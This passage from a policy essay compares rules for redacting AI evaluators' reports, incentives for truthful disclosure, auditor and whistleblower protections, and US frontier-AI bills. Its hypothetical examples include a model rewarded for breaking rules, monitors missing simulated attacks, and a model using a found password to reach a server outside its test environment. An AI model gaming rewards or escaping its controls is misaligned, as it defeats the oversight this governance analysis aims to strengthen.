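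A right of approval is much more powerful than a right to redact, because it lets a company hold back the entire report rather than just remove a paragraph. Anthropic's distinction also puts the strictest terms on the firms in the weakest position to resist them. Its first embedded evaluator, Accenture's AI business Faculty, may be one of these firms, although Anthropic said in September that it was still working out how evaluators would report their findings.

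More than 200 researchers, including the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, have signed a letter from evaluators that sets minimum conditions: independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. Protection from retaliation matters because a developer can punish evaluators for an unwelcome report by not inviting them back, even if it doesn't censor the report.

A developer can influence an outside report without threatening anyone, as METR and Redwood Research's report on the Hugging Face break-in shows. OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report, and METR and Redwood changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. But according to Reuters, they also told readers that their drafting and redaction decisions had been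 influenced by a worry that developers might stop inviting outsiders in after serious incidents.

Under the pilot that OpenAI announced in November, the evaluation group Transluce will publish what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused. On 3 December, the companies that had signed the White House's voluntary AI accord agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year. The agreed milestones listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* don't include a rule on what that auditor may publish.

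### Redaction rules compared

A reader needs to know what a company may remove, who decides, and whether the published version shows that something is missing.

| Document | What may be removed | Who decides | Is the reader told? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **California: documents published under SB 53** | Trade secrets; details that could harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security; anything another law protects | Developer | Yes, with the type of material and the reason, as far as secrecy allows |
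| **EU Code of Practice: public summaries** | Details that would weaken safeguards; sensitive commercial information | Developer | No duty to mark each removal |
| **Evaluators' reports on OpenAI** | Confidential information | OpenAI | Evaluators may say whether there were major redactions |
| **New evaluators' reports on Anthropic** | No published limit | Anthropic, through its right of approval | No published rule |
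| **US government records under FOIA** | Classified information, trade secrets and other listed exceptions | The agency, then a judge if someone sues | Yes, normally with the amount removed and the exception used |

Of the rules for developers' own documents, California's is the best. The developer must keep the unredacted text for five years, so an investigator can later check whether a claimed trade secret really was one. But the developer still decides what to redact, and nobody routinely reviews its redactions.

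The Code's public summaries are harder to read critically because a summary doesn't show where material was left out. OpenAI's practice of disclosing "major redactions" helps a little, but not enough, because the missing text could be a customer's password or the finding that the company's monitors didn't work.

### Would a neutral reviewer help?

FOIA suggests a stricter rule for audit reports. Whenever a developer and an auditor disagreed, a neutral reviewer would read the disputed passage and decide, and the published report would mark every removal with its reason. Suppose an auditor has finished its report on Tarn, and Tarn objects to four passages:

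| Passage | Tarn's objection | Reasonable ruling | Mark in the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larch found an unpatched flaw in a named firewall | Attackers could use it | Remove the details until a fix is available | "Security, until patched" |
| Training rewarded Larch for finishing tasks even when it broke rules | Trade secret | Keep the finding, remove the formula | "Trade secret" |
| A manager refused a request to repeat the cyber tests | Confidential staff matter | Keep the refusal, remove the name | "Personal data" |
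| Tarn's monitors missed 30% of simulated attacks | Attackers would learn of the weakness | Keep the figure, remove the methods that worked | "Security" |

The reviewer would be most useful for the second passage, where the trade secret and the safety problem are nearly the same thing. According to Reuters, a person familiar with developers' past dealings with evaluators said such overlaps lead to arguments and redactions. Tarn would be tempted to remove the whole passage, while the auditor would be tempted to keep all of it. The reviewer, who has nothing to gain, could more easily find wording that protects the formula and still warns the reader.

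The reasons given for redactions would have to be short, because one like "unpatched flaw in the firewall" would reveal most of what the redaction was meant to hide. Readers could still learn something from labels of a word or two. If a chapter on monitoring had 40 redactions marked "trade secret", they would have good reason to be suspicious.

The reviewer's workload would be manageable. If five developers each had four audits a year, with 30 disputed passages per audit, the reviewer would make 600 rulings a year, which would take 300 hours at half an hour each. Letting the auditor publish after a deadline of perhaps ten working days would keep a developer from using the process to delay a report. Passages about unpatched flaws would need an exception.

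Finding the reviewer would be much harder. They would have to understand how companies train frontier models, keep secrets, and not hope for a job with either side. A retired judge with technical advisers might be suitable, as might a civilian regulator if it were independent enough. The reviewer would also be one more person who could leak. On national security, they would probably defer to the agencies, as American judges usually do in FOIA cases.

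A reviewer also can't restore a sentence that the auditor decided not to write. METR and Redwood made their most delicate decisions while drafting, and no mark in the final text would have shown them. Auditors could partly solve this by sending a first draft to the regulator before the developer saw it, so an official could compare it with the final version.

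## What makes developers report truthfully?

Redaction rules deal with what a developer or auditor has already written down. Whether they write the truth depends largely on what they stand to gain or lose by it. According to one well-known economic argument, companies will reveal everything voluntarily, but only under conditions that AI developers rarely meet.

### When silence gives a company away

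Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom made this argument in separate papers in 1981. Suppose five developers have safety scores of 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10. Customers know the range of scores but not which developer has which, and they pay more for a safer model. A developer can publish its score or stay silent, but it can't publish a false one.

At first, customers assume that a silent company is average and value it at 50. The two best companies are worth more than that, so they publish, which lowers the average of the companies that stay silent.

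| Round | Scores of the silent companies | What customers assume about a silent company | Who publishes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90, 70, 50, 30, 10 | 50 | 90 and 70 |
| 2 | 50, 30, 10 | 30 | 50 |
| 3 | 30, 10 | 20 | 30 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | Nobody needs to |

Economists use the term unraveling for a process in which companies disclose their scores in turn, from best to worst, until only the worst company is silent and customers can infer its score. AI developers have stopped well short of this, as their low scores in the Foundation Model Transparency Index show.

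One reason is that disclosure can hurt the company that discloses. Suppose rivals learn from the report, and this hurts the company as much as losing 25 points would. The companies with 90 and 70 still publish. The company with 50 stays silent, because publishing would leave it with the equivalent of 25, while customers assume that any silent company has 30. The process stops there, with three companies silent.

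A company may also be silent because it has nothing to publish. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information even when disclosing it wouldn't affect their firm's future earnings. His explanation was that investors can't tell whether a manager has the information. Suppose the five scores are equally common among 1,000 companies, and half of the companies never ran the safety test. The 500 untested companies would average 50 if tested. If the 200 tested companies that scored 10 or 30 also stay silent, the average for all 700 is about 41. A company that scored 30 gains by staying silent, because customers can't tell it from the untested companies and judge it by the group's average.

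The argument also depends on customers caring about the score. Someone choosing a chatbot for office work may not care much whether it could help a stranger attack a power grid. Market pressure is probably too weak to make companies disclose catastrophic risks, because most of the harm would fall on people who never bought the product.

### The advantage of not looking

A law that requires companies to report what they know also gives them a reason to avoid finding out about problems. Suppose Tarn, the fictional developer, could test whether its model Larch can escape its controls. The test costs $2 million and has a 20% chance of revealing a problem that Tarn would have to report. Fixing the problem would delay the release, at a cost of $40 million. Running the test therefore costs Tarn an average of $2 million + 0.2 × $40 million = $10 million, while skipping it costs nothing until something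 goes wrong.

A heavier fine for hiding results doesn't help. It may make things worse, because a company that could have tested and kept the result to itself would now rather not test at all, and then even its own engineers wouldn't know about the problem.

If the law requires Tarn to test and Tarn has a 50% chance of getting caught when it skips the test, a fine above $20 million makes testing the cheaper choice. The duty to test also deals with Dye's problem. Once everybody knows that Tarn must have a result, Tarn can no longer stay silent and let people assume it doesn't have one.

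SB 53 mainly requires developers to report. It requires a large developer to run a test only if the developer has promised that test in its own frontier AI framework.

The EU's Code of Practice goes further. Kodama and Chen explain that signatories must evaluate their models with adequate staff and computing power, and that the Code recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days before release. Signatories must also use independent outside evaluators, unless the new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an existing one.

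A company that is required to test its models can choose an easy test or do a hard one badly. Regulators can set minimum standards, but these will go out of date unless regulators revise them often. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes revising them on a regular cycle. Under its plan, each developer would have to explain why its tests are sufficient. Government examiners would run their own tests and inspect the developer's practices, which could reveal that a test never took place.

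### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Auditors have incentives too, and the best evidence on how to change them comes from a two-year experiment involving polluting factories in Gujarat, India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran it with the state's pollution regulator and describe it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

Since 1996, Gujarat had required certain plants to hire a private auditor, who measured their pollution three times a year and reported to the regulator. The system had safeguards on paper. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports. But plants typically paid about $480 for an audit, well below the estimated cost of doing one properly, so some auditors presumably weren't taking all the measurements.

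The experiment covered 473 plants, and Duflo and colleagues randomly put about half of them under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, which covered the cost of the work.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned about $1,050 per audit, and the least accurate quarter $700.

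Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for soot and other airborne particles, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come simply from hiring better auditors.

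The plants' average pollution then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, although the estimate shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 if a few extreme readings are capped. Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Cleaner plants had little to fear from an honest audit, because the regulator mostly kept its harshest measures, such as threatening closure or cutting off a plant's power, for extreme pollution. It used them in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than 10 times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

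Duflo and colleagues introduced the new rules as a package, so they can't tell how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus mattered, but that comparison wasn't randomised. The regulator was convinced enough to include random assignment, fixed fees and repeat checks in its 2015 audit scheme, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*.

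### From factories to AI developers

The lesson about incentives probably carries over to AI, but the method is harder to copy. Two people who measure the same chimney with the same instrument can expect similar answers, while honest AI auditors may disagree about whether a model is deceptive because they used different tests. A second team could still check the first by repeating a sample of its tests on the same version of the model, or by recalculating its figures from the company's logs.

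A small pool of auditors would also weaken random assignment. If only three were qualified, a developer could keep all of them friendly, for instance with the prospect of a well-paid job later. In AI, access can matter to auditors as much as money. METR and Redwood admitted that they worried about future invitations when they wrote about the Hugging Face break-in. A legal right to return might have removed that worry, but a fee from a central fund wouldn't have.

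ARI's plan comes closest to the Gujarat rules. At first, government examiners would do all the work. If a market of accredited private verifiers developed, each developer would eventually have two verifiers for each type of risk, one that it chose and one that the government assigned. Developers' fees would go through a fund run by the regulator, and no verifier could earn more than a set share of its income from one developer. A marked difference between the two assessments would trigger a review, which would serve much the same purpose as the repeat visits in Gujarat.

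The proposed FRONTIER Act, a federal bill from Representative Lori Trahan, would let developers choose their own verifiers. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office, the largest developers would retain a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. This is uncomfortably close to Gujarat's old system, in which clients also picked their own licensed auditors. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report each year on whether verifiers were independent of the industry, but this would help only if Congress acted on the reports.

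This problem does not arise in California because the state does not require audits. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but lawmakers dropped the requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to the California State Assembly.

### Is the fine big enough?

Under SB 53, a developer can be fined up to $1 million per violation for making false statements about catastrophic risk, failing to report incidents or failing to follow its own framework. San Francisco Public Press reports that an earlier version would have allowed $10 million for catastrophic incidents. The FRONTIER Act would allow up to $1 million per violation per day, and $10 million a day for defying an emergency order to suspend or restrict a model.

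Whether such fines deter a company depends on what it gains by cheating. Suppose a developer hides a bad test result, releases its model a month early and earns 10% more revenue that month. The gain is about $4.2 million for a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the level above which SB 53's stricter duties apply, and about $417 million for one with $50 billion. The table assumes a 20% chance of getting caught, a single violation lasting 30 days, and the maximum fine.

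| Law | Maximum fine | Expected fine | More than the smaller company gains? | More than the larger company gains? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SB 53** | $1 million | $200,000 | No | No |
| **FRONTIER Act (proposed)** | $30 million | $6 million | Yes | No |
| **EU AI Act** | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | €3 million (smaller company); $300 million (larger) | No | No, but close |

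SB 53's fine is too small to deter either company, even one that is certain to get caught. A prosecutor might find several violations in one episode, but the fines would exceed the smaller company's gain only if there were five violations, and the larger company's only if there were more than 400. The FRONTIER Act's daily fine works much better against the smaller company, but the larger one would have to expect its violation to last nearly six years before the fine outweighed the gain. Only the European fine grows with the company, and it would deter the larger one if the chance of detection rose to 28%.

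These sums somewhat overstate the temptation, because they compare fines with extra revenue rather than profit. A company that gets caught may also lose customers, face lawsuits or have to withdraw the model. The larger company would lose about $137 million in revenue for each day all its products were off the market, so a credible power to suspend a model may deter it more than any fine in the table.

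A regulator can also discourage cheating by raising the chance of detection, but this is harder than raising a fine because somebody who knows the truth has to come forward.

### What pilots get for reporting mistakes

Aviation regulators persuade people to report by promising not to punish them for honest mistakes. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an instruction about how low they could fly, and all 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly escaped. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's pilots.

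The US set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System soon afterwards. NASA has run it since 1976, instead of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), because pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send NASA confidential reports, and NASA removes anything that identifies the sender before sharing the lessons.

Reporters also get some protection from penalties. If a pilot reports a violation to NASA within 10 days, the FAA won't fine them or suspend their licence even if it finds out about the violation in another way, though it can still record it. The violation must have been unintentional, and the pilot must not have committed another in the previous five years. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

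There is good evidence that such promises lead people to report. NASA now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year. When Denmark gave air traffic controllers confidentiality and protection from punishment in 2001, reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year.

The evidence that these reports prevent crashes is weaker. Flying has become much safer since the 1970s, but airlines also got better engines, navigation and collision warnings over the same period. The number of reports also can't show whether a danger is becoming more common, because people choose what to report. Still, it's hard to see how anyone could fix a confusing instruction without hearing from the pilots who misunderstood it.

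An AI version could let engineers at Tarn tell a neutral body that Larch had reached a server outside its test environment. That body could then warn other developers without naming Tarn. It would need to be separate from the regulator that imposes fines, as NASA is. ARI's plan would offer companies some of the same protection. It would not penalize a developer for a truthful disclosure alone, and it would protect one that corrected its own filing errors in good faith. Knowingly false statements would remain punishable.

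Such a promise has to be narrow. If Tarn could escape all consequences by reporting an incident, it could take reckless risks and report the incident afterwards. Protecting the report while leaving Tarn responsible for any harm would avoid most of this problem.

### Whistleblowers

Confidential reporting helps with mistakes that people are willing to admit. When a company's managers want to hide something, the regulator may need an employee to report it without their knowledge.

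SB 53 protects such employees, but the protection depends on who they are and what they report. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* distinguishes reports that a company has broken the law from reports of a danger that may not be illegal. Any employee can safely make the first kind of report to the authorities. Only "covered employees", whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, have the additional protection for the second. In both cases, the employee needs reasonable cause to believe the report. At Tarn, the rules would work roughly like this:

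| Person | What they report | Protected under SB 53? |
|---|---|---|
| **Salesperson** | Tarn's published report misleads readers about a catastrophic risk | Yes, because that breaks the law |
| **Safety researcher** | Larch could cause a catastrophe, but Tarn has broken no law | Yes, if the danger meets the law's definition |
| **Salesperson** | The same danger | Probably not |
| **Contractor who ran the cyber tests** | Either | Probably not, though one who worked full-time for years might persuade a court |
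| **Outside evaluator** | Either | No |

The gap for contractors and evaluators is the hardest to justify, because developers often use them for the tests that safety claims depend on. Earlier drafts of SB 53 covered contractors, advisers and board members. According to San Francisco Public Press, lawmakers removed these groups in early September 2025, a few weeks before the bill became law. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, told the outlet that companies feared unfair accusations and leaks of trade secrets. The law could address these fair concerns by protecting contractors only when they report confidentially to a government office.

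The definition of catastrophic risk is another obstacle because an employee has to judge whether a danger meets the law's threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. LawAI worries that this uncertainty will keep people quiet. San Francisco Public Press goes further and lists employees as unprotected before harm occurs, but the same article makes an exception for predicted catastrophes. LawAI's reading fits the law's wording better, since a covered employee can report a danger before anyone is hurt.

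SB 53 also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for covered employees, send monthly updates to those who report a concern, and brief the board every quarter. The channel could solve many problems without involving the authorities. But an employee who uses it in good faith without "reasonable cause" for the concern may have no claim under the law if managers identify and punish them.

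The state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliation, which is trivial for a large developer, so a lawsuit is the more serious threat. LawAI says a whistleblower can win damages and a court order, and that the company may have to prove it would have acted the same way without the report. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* argues that the remedies are unclear and lack compensatory and punitive damages. This disagreement is itself a problem, because employees deciding whether to risk their careers need to know what they could recover in court.

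Employees may also risk losing company shares worth more than their salary. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, told a US Senate hearing in 2024 that departing staff would lose all their equity unless they promised not to criticise the company. San Francisco Public Press notes that SB 53 doesn't mention such clawbacks.

What happens after a report is also uncertain. Under California's *SB 53*, covered employees' reports are exempt from public-records requests, which protects the employees but makes inaction harder to notice. The state's Attorney General can enforce the law's penalties, but LawAI points out that the office has no clear mandate to step in when a company creates a danger without breaking the law.

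Other jurisdictions fill some of these gaps. New York relies on its existing whistleblower law, which covers contractors and has no 50-person threshold. From August 2026, EU protections against retaliation were due to cover people who report AI Act violations, and the AI Office has an online reporting tool. The summary of the FRONTIER Act lists no whistleblower protections. This is a strange omission, because the bill's daily fines depend on somebody discovering the violation.

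### Researchers outside the company

Outside researchers can't see a company's internal emails, but they can often find flaws in a released model and report them without risking their jobs. However, testing a model's safeguards usually means asking for things the terms of use forbid, so the company could close the researcher's account or sue.

US law only partly protects outside researchers who test AI models. Since 2022, the Justice Department's policy has been not to prosecute good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law, but companies can still sue. The policy was also written for conventional software flaws, and persuading a chatbot to give dangerous advice may not count as security research. In 2024, US copyright officials refused to exempt research on AI bias and other harmful outputs from the ban on bypassing digital locks, partly because they thought the obstacles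 to this research came from other sources, such as account suspensions.

Longpre and colleagues, who proposed a standard form for flaw reports, also want developers to offer researchers a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against those who follow agreed rules. For AI, the safe harbour should include a promise not to close these researchers' accounts, since a researcher without access can't check whether the developer has fixed a reported flaw.

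Criminals might claim to be researchers, so the rules should depend on conduct. They could require researchers to report a dangerous flaw privately first, avoid other people's data and stop once they have shown that the flaw exists. A company could still suspend an account while it checked, provided it gave a reason and somebody independent could review the decision. If companies can choose whether to promise researchers these protections, those with the most to hide are the least likely to do so. A legal duty would fix that and would place very little burden on a well-run developer.

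## How do current laws and bills combine the instruments?

Two bills in the US Congress combine the four instruments in nearly opposite ways. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, relies on published documents, incident reports and audits, and doesn't require developers to submit models to the government. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, relies mainly on model submission. Neither is law, and both will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless it passes them first, though their sponsors could reintroduce them in the next Congress.

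### Three sizes of developer

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, divides developers into three tiers. A frontier developer has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a very large frontier developer, these thresholds rise to $5 billion and $10 billion. The dollar amounts are totals for the past 36 months and include affiliated companies. Each tier has all the duties of the tiers below it.

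A developer leaves the lowest tier only if it meets both the revenue test and the spending test. A company that raised $12 billion from investors, spent it all on training and sold nothing would stay in that tier, which requires no framework, audit or verifier. If it kept its model in-house, it wouldn't have to produce a transparency report either. The revenue test presumably exists to spare start-ups, but spending is a better guide to how capable a company's models are.

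The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them, so only Congress could tighten them as training became more efficient.

### What two developers would owe

Suppose the next Congress passes the bill unchanged and it becomes law on 1 July 2027. Tarn, the fictional developer, has had $6 billion in revenue over the past 36 months and spent $12 billion on AI development, so it counts as a very large developer. It has trained a new version of its model Larch with 3 × 10^26 operations and wants to release it on 1 September 2028. Fen, a smaller fictional company, has had $60 million in revenue, spent $1.2 billion and also trained a model above the compute threshold, so it counts as a large developer.

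Most reports would go to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The verifier's date in the table assumes that this official licenses the first verifier on 1 April 2028.

| Tarn's duty | Recipient | Date | Does Fen have it too? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Report critical safety incidents** | Under Secretary; police if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours to the police. The reporting channel must exist by 28 December 2027 | Yes |
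| **Publish a frontier AI framework** | Public | 1 July 2028, with a yearly review | Yes |
| **Register its owners, offices and contacts, and pay a fee** | Under Secretary | 1 July 2028, then yearly | Yes |
| **Hire an auditor to check that it follows its framework** | Public, Under Secretary, US Attorney General and interested state attorneys general, with redactions | 1 July 2028, then yearly; publication within 30 days of receiving the report | Yes |
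| **Summarise catastrophic risks from internal use** | Under Secretary | Every three months, or as agreed | Yes |
| **Publish a transparency report on the new model** | Public | By the release on 1 September 2028 | Yes, for its own model |
| **Hire a licensed verifier** | Under Secretary and Tarn; public, with redactions | 1 April 2029; reports at least every six months | No |
| **Respond to the verifier's recommendations** | Verifier, then Under Secretary | 14 days, then 30 days, after receiving the report | No |

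Fen is exempt only from the verifier requirement. California's SB 53 would require much less of it, because the law's heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and Fen averages $20 million.

The most demanding check would also come last. Tarn might not receive its first verifier's report until October 2029, more than two years after the bill became law and 13 months after Tarn released Larch. By then, developers would have replaced most of today's models.

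### What the audits would check

The annual auditor checks whether Tarn follows its own framework, while the verifier checks whether the framework and Tarn's safeguards are good enough. Tarn could pass the annual audit with a weak framework if it followed that framework, although the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements.

The verifier applies an odd standard. Tarn must achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as making a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A 1% chance of a $100 billion disaster has an expected cost of $1 billion, so a model with that risk would pass if its anticipated benefits were worth $2 billion. Nobody can estimate the risk or the benefits well, and Tarn would have a strong incentive to be optimistic about the benefits.

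The bill is much stronger on access. The verifier could see unredacted records, systems and staff on request when it reasonably needed them, and would have to describe in its report any serious limits on what it saw. That goes well beyond what OpenAI gave its first embedded assessors. The Under Secretary and Tarn would receive the finished report at the same time, so Tarn couldn't ask for changes before officials had it.

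The bill also gives verifiers a reason to be strict, even though developers choose them. A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had passed did not meet the standard, unless it had reported the fault and the developer had failed to fix it. But the bill protects verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, which would make them easier to recruit but leave the Commerce Department as almost the only body that could punish a careless one.

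If officials thought Tarn had cut too much from the public version of a verifier's report, the Under Secretary would review the redactions within 30 days. The verifier couldn't request a review. The bill is unclear about how much of the annual audit officials would see. One clause gives the Under Secretary a redacted copy, while another requires developers to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything they publish with redactions.

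The FRONTIER Act's definition of an incident improves on those in the state laws. California and New York require developers to report a loss of control or stolen weights only if somebody dies or is injured. The bill drops that condition for both. It would probably have covered the break-in at Hugging Face, and perhaps the case in which Larch used a password it had found to reach another server. But the bill doesn't define loss of control, so developers would still have to guess whether small lapses count.

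### Thirty days with the NSA

Gottheimer, a Democrat on the House intelligence committee, called the June executive order a step in the right direction but said that its voluntary nature "lacks real teeth" (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, 2026). His bill with Lawler, a Republican, would make review by the NSA compulsory.

The Commerce Department would write regulations for the models covered, in coordination with the Defense Department, the NSA and other officials, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. If they covered Larch, Tarn would have these duties:

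| Tarn's duty | Recipient | Date |
|---|---|---|
| **Give access to Larch** | NSA | By 2 August 2028 for a release on 1 September, or 3 July if the review takes the full 60 days |
| **Hand over information on training, safety tests and release plans** | NSA | Before the release, for the review |
| **Carry out the NSA's recommendations** | NSA | Generally before the release |
| **Submit Larch again** | NSA | Before deploying a substantially modified version |

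Fen would go through the same review if the regulations covered its model. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. This review would be broader than the voluntary scheme, whose benchmark covers only cyber capabilities. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* explains that the review would last 30 days, with one possible 30-day extension. If the government missed its deadline, Tarn could release the model.

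The two bills would reveal different things about Tarn. The NSA would measure Larch's hacking ability before release, but would probably never learn that a manager had refused to repeat Tarn's own cyber tests. An auditor might find this out, perhaps months after release. If Tarn used a version only internally, the NSA's review and the transparency report would not apply to it, but the FRONTIER Act's incident reports, quarterly summaries and verifiers would.

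Congress could pass both bills, but they might conflict. The FRONTIER Act makes the Commerce Secretary's emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model on the ground that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Under the Act, no other law authorises such a restriction unless it expressly mentions the emergency-order section. If the NSA held up Larch because of an urgent weapons risk, Tarn could argue that only the Commerce Secretary had the power to do so. Congress could prevent this by expressly mentioning that section in the second bill.

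### The Energy Department's version

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed compulsory testing in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Their bill would set up a testing programme at the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer couldn't deploy such a model without taking part, and the department could ask for the model's code, training data and weights.

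The Department of Energy is a reasonable choice because it runs the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons. These laboratories have secure buildings, cleared scientists and some of the world's fastest computers. If they obtained a model's weights, they could examine it more deeply than the NSA could through a developer's interface, but they would also have to guard the copies.

Hawley and Blumenthal see planning for extreme scenarios as a strength of their bill, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. They also believe both parties want to address the highest-risk AI, even though the White House warns that heavy regulation would help China. Gottheimer and Lawler's partnership is some evidence of that bipartisan interest, but Congress hasn't passed either bill.

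### How the states add auditing

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier models. All three laws require developers to disclose how they manage catastrophic risks, but only Illinois requires third-party audits, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The law firm considers the audit requirement the closest state parallel to the verifiers in the federal proposals.

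Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026, and its disclosure duties begin in January 2027 (Mills, 2026, *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*). The law requires annual audits from 2028. The delay is reasonable because auditors need a record of what the developer promised and did before they have much to check. It also gives developers a year to find one of the few firms qualified to do the work.

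California has started by preparing a market for AI auditors through two recent laws. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that assess the safety of AI systems, and AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence and integrity, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

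According to the California State Assembly, an earlier version of SB 813 would have created a state commission to write two sets of audit standards, one for compliance with the law and one for showing whether a system went substantially beyond it. The version of AB 1405 that the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) analysed set minimum standards for audits carried out under other state laws. SB 53 doesn't require any audits, so a frontier developer in California can ignore AB 1405's auditor registry, though the registry could help developers that need an auditor for Illinois.

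Governor Gavin Newsom wants to close this gap. On 18 September he ordered state agencies to speed up work on the two laws and asked a group of experts how to strengthen SB 53. The resulting recommendations, published on 18 November, propose that:

- the state sets baseline safety standards, which companies currently write for themselves
- companies undergo independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment
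- companies report more kinds of incident and have verified plans for shutting a model down
- the state can order an immediate shutdown in an emergency
- the state can cap the use of AI to build more powerful AI without human input

Verification during training would change disclosure the most, because outsiders could examine a model before anyone else outside the company, or most of its staff, had used it. But these are only recommendations, and most would need new legislation. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so the legislature and his successor will decide whether to adopt them.

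Virginia has been more cautious. Its new law requires officials to study whether independent verifiers are feasible and what effect they would have, but places no duties on developers.

### Should federal law displace state law?

The FRONTIER Act could preempt much of this state legislation. It would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in third-party auditing, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risk. Rep. Trahan's office names SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of laws the bill targets. States could still protect children, set rules for their own purchases and regulate how other businesses use AI.

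The July clause does not expire, and it covers fewer subjects than the one in the Great American AI Act, the discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June. DLA Piper notes that the draft would have displaced state laws specifically regulating the development of any AI model, but for only three years unless Congress renewed it.

Supporters of federal preemption object to having many sets of rules. MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* reports that Representative Erin Houchin, who backed the June draft, warned that "a patchwork of fifty different state laws" would leave the US behind China. In Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Obernolte and Trahan presented their draft as a bipartisan start on a clear national framework. The White House agrees that federal rules should override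 state laws, and in December 2025 it set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

Mills reports that by March 2026, lawmakers in 45 states had introduced 1,561 bills related to AI. Only three states have laws on frontier safety, however, and New York copied California's definition of an incident almost word for word. A developer could usually comply with both by meeting the shorter deadline. The argument that state laws form a patchwork therefore applies much better to AI law in general than to these three laws, though it would be stronger if 20 more states passed their own frontier safety laws.

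The AFL-CIO, the largest American federation of unions, opposes preemption because it would limit states' ability to protect workers. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called it "a generational mistake" because states have acted on technology while Congress stalled. The consumer group Public Citizen called the June draft a "disastrous proposal", according to Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation*. All three were responding to the June draft, and the narrower July bill addresses some of their complaints. It also lets state attorneys general receive developers' reports and sue for penalties. But Carson wants states to be able to write stricter rules, which the July bill would still prevent.

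Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called an earlier proposal for a 10-year ban on state AI regulation "too blunt". He urged Congress to make developers disclose their test methods and publish plans for reducing risks. The FRONTIER Act would require roughly that, so his objection to the ban doesn't obviously apply to the Act.

The clause has a serious timing flaw. Preemption would presumably begin the day the bill became law, because the bill sets no later date for it, but the main federal duties would start later. In the example, California could no longer enforce its framework rule from 1 July 2027, and no federal rule would replace it until 1 July 2028. For incidents, the gap could last nearly six months. A court might decide that the word "new" exempts existing laws, but the sponsors' list of targets suggests that they meant to preempt those laws too. Congress could avoid the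 gap by keeping each state rule in force until the matching federal rule took effect.

Under the clause, California could adopt only part of what Newsom recommended. The clause doesn't mention shutdowns, so the state could probably still give itself the power to order one. But it couldn't require the independent verification that would help it decide when to use that power.

### A civilian or a security agency?

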